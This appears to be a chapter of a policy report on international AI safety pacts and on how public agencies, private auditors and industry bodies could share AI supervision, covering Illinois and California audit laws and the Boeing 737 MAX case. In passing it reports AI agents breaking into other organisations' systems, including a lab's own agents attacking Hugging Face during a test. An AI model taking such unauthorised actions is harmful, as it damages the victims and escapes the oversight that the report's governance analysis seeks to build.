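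Both governments and companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies among the signatories. The list doesn't include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese lab. The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the US didn't sign.

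Two promises in the French communiqué could extend supervisors' reach if the signatories keep them. Non-sensitive test results would go into a shared public repository in a standard format, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). This would give smaller countries evidence they can't produce themselves. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A victim in Norway with a clear right to sue an American lab would not have to wait for an American agency to act. For now, the communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews (2026) points out.

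Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four aims as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. UK AISI is to draft technical standards for the talks. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, reports that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval.

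Burnham's model is the G20's response, under Gordon Brown, to the 2008 financial crisis. One of the more practical results of Brown's 2009 London summit was a three-month deadline for supervisors to set up the remaining supervisory colleges for major cross-border financial firms. An agreement to create colleges for the leading AI labs would be a modest result for Manchester, but easier to carry out than a promise of human control.

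China has created an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Xinhua lists general aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no inspections or duties for developers. China has also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, mainly for developing countries, which may attract members more than any safety rule would. The Hassabis framework, by comparison, gives African governments no say in which models reach their markets, as TechCentral notes.

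In September Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two governments that matter most, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. If a Chinese lab's agent broke into an American hospital, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, but nothing made public would oblige Beijing to let American investigators see the agent's records.

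Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement does not cover what the labs do.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would still need enough confidence that the other was also holding back. In a September address to the UN Security Council, Amodei proposed international systems for evaluating and verifying AI capabilities (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). The US-China dialogue has so far covered warnings and testing methods, and neither would let Washington verify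 that a lab in Hangzhou had paused a training run.

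## Dividing the work between public and private bodies

Governments rarely supervise a dangerous industry alone. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft, and the SEC leaves most examinations of brokers to FINRA. An AI agency could likewise keep some of the six tasks of supervision and delegate the rest to private firms, but it would need a way to tell which tasks it can safely delegate.

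### Which tasks need a public body

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection systems to see when governments do the work themselves. Eight are American and cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms.

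An audit has three steps in their account: someone devises the test, someone collects the evidence and someone judges it. Public bodies take on more of this work when an audit is "critical", which depends on four conditions:

- A failure could badly hurt people outside the company.
- Experts are still unsure how large the risks are.
- Checking the company's claims is expensive.
- The evidence itself would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

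Public bodies also do more where a few firms dominate a market, since an agency can examine five companies more easily than 5,000. Radio devices, by contrast, are far too numerous for officials to test, and a faulty one does little harm, so private laboratories collect and judge the evidence while the government checks the laboratories.

To compare the industries, Stein and colleagues rated each one low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on the four conditions and on market concentration, public attention and the rarity of the skills an auditor needs. They then averaged the ratings.

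| Audit | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 2.7 |
| Airliners | 2.4 |
| Medical software | 2.3 |
| Large online platforms | 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids and defence contractors | 1.9 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 |
| Company accounts; radio devices | 1.4 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7 to 2.9 |

The range for AI is too wide for the method to settle the argument by itself. Someone who thinks the risks are modest would put AI between financial securities and the power grid, while someone who expects catastrophes would put it above nuclear plants. But in 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, which makes the bottom of the range hard to defend.

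If the risks are high, Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts those bodies appoint, to run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings or that could reveal how to misuse it. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check a lab's management, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks. This division seems sensible, because a tester who learns which prompts get a model to help with a biological weapon has more dangerous knowledge than an auditor who learns that a lab's risk committee never meets.

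The study's main weakness, which its authors acknowledge, is that it describes who does the work in each industry without measuring whether they do it well. Company accounts get one of the lowest ratings, which may be too low given the accounting fraud at Enron.

Their staffing estimates are also rough. They scaled each regulator's staff to the size of the AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024, and concluded that AI would need hundreds of public auditors. The aviation model gave 600 to 900 people. With the $200 billion of revenue in the earlier fee example, the same method would give 4,800 to 7,200 people to supervise about five labs. The number of models is a better guide to staffing needs than revenue.

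Private firms may be most useful for checking how organizations use AI models, rather than how labs develop them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employer can use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs an outside check. An agency could examine the few dozen frontier models that appear each year, but not the thousands of ways hospitals, banks and employers use them. Kalkar and colleagues would still have lawmakers, not private verifiers, decide which risks call for regulation.

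### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In their 2023 version, the government licenses several private regulators, and every AI company must buy supervision from one of them. Companies can compare the regulators' prices and methods and switch between them.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version of the scheme. A government commission would license private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards and audit its clients once a year. As a reward, a certified developer could no longer be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for injury and damage, when somebody else misused its model.

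For example, if criminals used a certified model to break into a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still sue if the developer's own agents broke in during a test. Ball's protection would therefore not have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

Ball argues that electricity companies don't pay for crimes committed with electricity, and that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first real safety standards for AI. He also expects competing regulators to keep costs down and try new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance. The merits of the trade depend on how much the fear of lawsuits already restrains labs. If it restrains them a lot, the public would be giving up a working safeguard for an untested one. Ball would accept a weaker version in which labs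 lose their protection from lawsuits above some level of damage, such as $500 million, so they would still have to worry about the worst accidents.

The danger is that labs would choose the most lenient regulator. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax regulator's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful lab would therefore want to avoid a regulator with careless clients.

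How well this works depends on how likely the commission is to act. Suppose the protection is worth $400 million a year to a lab, and a lenient regulator would save it $50 million a year in tests and delays. The lab does better with the lenient regulator unless the chance of losing the protection is more than one in eight each year. If three of the five leading labs had picked the same regulator, the commission might well hesitate to expose all three to lawsuits at once, so competition between regulators works less well with five companies than with many.

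### The Illinois and California laws

From 2028, Illinois will require every frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor each year. Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audits as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

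According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

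The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A lab that had promised little could pass, as with the early audits under Google's FARO. Kalkar and colleagues note that Illinois also requires auditors to be competent but names no public body to approve them. A lab could therefore interview several firms and hire the one that seemed least demanding. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

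California, by contrast, will vet the private firms but won't make anyone use them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, and SB 813, which creates a more selective status called "independent verification organization." Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for this status, which is for organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It will also write procedures for removing a verifier that misleads the agency, hides a conflict of interest or lets its cybersecurity lapse. A verifier may charge the company it assesses market-rate fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the outcome.

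SB 813 was originally much closer to Ball's proposal. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private regulators and required courts to presume that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. Under the signed law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits but lets victims keep more of their rights.

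| | Regulatory market | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must labs take part? | Yes for Hadfield and Clark; no for Ball | Yes, if large | No |
| Who approves the private firm? | Government | Nobody | A state agency |
| Who picks it? | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Who pays it? | The lab | The lab | The lab, if it wants an audit |
| What can a lax firm lose? | Its licence, and its clients' legal protection | Its reputation | Its designation |

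The California and Illinois laws would work better together. If Illinois accepted only auditors that California had vetted, labs would have to use those auditors and would have fewer lenient firms to choose from.

In every column of the table, the lab still picks and pays its examiner, and there is good evidence that this matters. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors. Auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

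An AI agency could assign testers at random, pay them centrally and have their tests repeated, as in Gujarat. Random assignment would help less than it did there, because perhaps only three or four organisations can test a frontier model for a given danger, and a lab would soon know them all. Central payment and repeated tests would work even with only two testers.

### What happened when Boeing certified Boeing

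Stein and colleagues give aviation one of the highest ratings in their comparison and describe public bodies as heavily involved in every step of certifying an airliner. But the FAA delegated most of the approvals for the 737 MAX to Boeing itself.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do it on the government's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. From 2009, Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers, while the FAA supervised Boeing's procedures. About 1,500 Boeing employees eventually had this authority, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

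The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the MAX project went on. At first it let Boeing approve 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91.

The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction, and he considered the result catastrophic. A House committee found that several of the authorised employees knew about that test but that none told the FAA. Faulty sensor readings later set off MCAS in both fatal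 MAX crashes.

The authorised employees were supposed to be loyal to the FAA, but Boeing controlled their pay and promotion. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported signs of undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each authorised employee individually and give them advisers at the agency. Managers who interfere with their work can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's input. The FAA also has to check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets a company approve a critical system.

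Congress did not end delegation. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2024, after the reform, an expert panel found that Boeing could still put pressure on its authorised employees by retaliating against them, for instance through their pay. After the crashes, the FAA took back the final sign-off on each new MAX, but it began sharing that job with Boeing again in September 2025.

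An AI supervisor would also be tempted to rely on the company's own staff, since the people who built a new model understand it best. The licensed safety officers whom Thomas proposes could sign off on their own lab's evaluations. Their position would be much like that of Boeing's authorised employees, so the supervisor should at least approve each officer, and preferably pay them too. The history of MCAS also suggests that permission to self-certify should lapse when a product changes. Giving a tested model new tools or letting it reason for much longer may make it far more capable, as Boeing's changes did with MCAS, and the old test results would then no longer apply.

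### What the US constitution allows

Boeing's employees acted under an agency that could overrule them. A private body that decided by itself whether a lab could release a model would run into the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule that stops Congress from giving government power to private parties without adequate public control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission set them.

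Alpine Securities, a small brokerage firm, used this rule against FINRA. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion, partly over the fees it charged customers. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of ignoring an order to stop and opened a faster case that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the matter. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, two to one, that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would probably have put the firm out of business at once, so winning a later appeal would have helped it little. The ruling was only preliminary, and the court let the rest of FINRA's case continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

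Courts have disagreed about how the rule applies to horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a new private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of the sport's doping and safety rules, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). An appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could approve or reject the Authority's rules but not change them. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted how the rules were now made but objected to how the Authority enforced them, because the Authority could investigate and punish people before the FTC had any say. Two other appeals courts disagreed, partly because the FTC can review penalties and write rules that limit the Authority.

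In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the lower courts to reconsider in light of a ruling from the same week, which let a private company help run a telephone subsidy because federal officials kept the final decision. The order didn't resolve the disagreement about enforcement. A year later, Thomas was still warning that an AI body with exclusive power to enforce its rules would raise constitutional problems.

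Alpine's case is probably the most relevant to an AI body with power to block releases. A refusal takes effect immediately, and a model can be out of date before an appeal ends. A court might therefore insist that a public official confirm the refusal before it takes effect. The government could reply that a lab that can't release one model still has others to sell, whereas Alpine stood to lose its whole business. Congress could avoid most of the legal risk by having the private body recommend a block and giving a public agency a few days to accept or reject it. The agency would need its own experts to evaluate the recommendation properly, so the doctrine makes it hard for an industry body to replace public technical staff altogether.

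A purely voluntary body such as SAFA mostly avoids the problem, because it uses no government power when it criticises or expels a member. Licensed testers avoid it too if they only report what they find and an agency decides what to do.

*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court rulings have made it easier for companies to challenge public agencies' rules and resist their penalties, and that much of AI governance will therefore come from industry self-regulation in the near term. This argument is stronger for voluntary standards than for bans, because a private body needs government power to ban something and must accept the limits that come with that power.

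### One disputed release under three supervisors

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in 21 days. An outside tester reports today that the model's safeguards are easy to defeat and that, without them, the model would help a moderately skilled criminal break into hospital networks. The lab has run its own tests and thinks the tester is wrong. An industry-run body and a public agency would handle this disagreement differently.

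In a voluntary body like SAFA, the tester would report the result to the lab and perhaps to the body's staff. The staff could ask for a delay, repeat the test or threaten to publish the result, but the lab would decide when to release the model, and could do so on day 21 or even sooner. Neither the lab nor the hospitals would have anything to appeal. The government could still step in with as little warning as it gave with Fable 5.

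Under an industry body with a public backstop, the model would have to pass before release, so the lab would have to wait during a dispute. Thomas's procedure has four stages before court: talks on a remedy, the body's decision, an appeal to its board and an appeal to the public supervisor. If each took two weeks, the supervisor would rule on day 56. A lab that won only then would have lost 35 days, worth about $580 million at the earlier figure of $500 million for a month's lead. After the Alpine ruling, the supervisor would probably also have to confirm the hold by day 21, well before it heard the full appeal.

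If the tester worked under licence for a public agency, an arrangement Amodei would accept, its report would go to the agency and the lab on the same day. The agency could order a temporary hold within a day or two, or ask a judge for one if Congress required that. It could then get a second opinion. Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending a disputed finding to other qualified verifiers who took no part in the original work, and paying them from a reserve so that neither side can influence them. If this took two weeks, the agency could decide by day 21. The lab could then release its model on time if it turned out to be right, or go straight to court if it lost.

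| | Voluntary body | Industry body with public backstop | Agency with licensed testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The lab | The body, then the public supervisor | The agency |
| When could a final decision come, before any court case? | Whenever the lab likes | Day 56 | Day 21 |
| Where can the lab appeal? | It has no need to | Board, supervisor, federal court | Federal court |
| Who can act if the model gets through? | The government, with general powers such as export controls | The public supervisor | The agency |

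The agency looks faster here because fewer stages separate the tester from the court, and because the example assumes it has enough staff. An industry body could be as quick if a statute let the lab skip the board and go directly to the supervisor. An agency as small as CAISI might take months to find a second team.

The case is harder if the supervisor wrongly sides with the lab against the tester. A voluntary body's contract might forbid the tester to speak publicly. In Thomas's design, the public supervisor could take over the case, but someone would have to tell it about the disagreement. A public agency could also ignore its own tester, and a court would rarely make it act. Kalkar and colleagues would leave unresolved disputes visible in the assessment record and require a public statement of each evaluation's result and limits. If criminals later used the model against a hospital, the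 hospital's lawyers could start from these documents. Under Ball's scheme, they would also have to show that the lab was at least grossly negligent.
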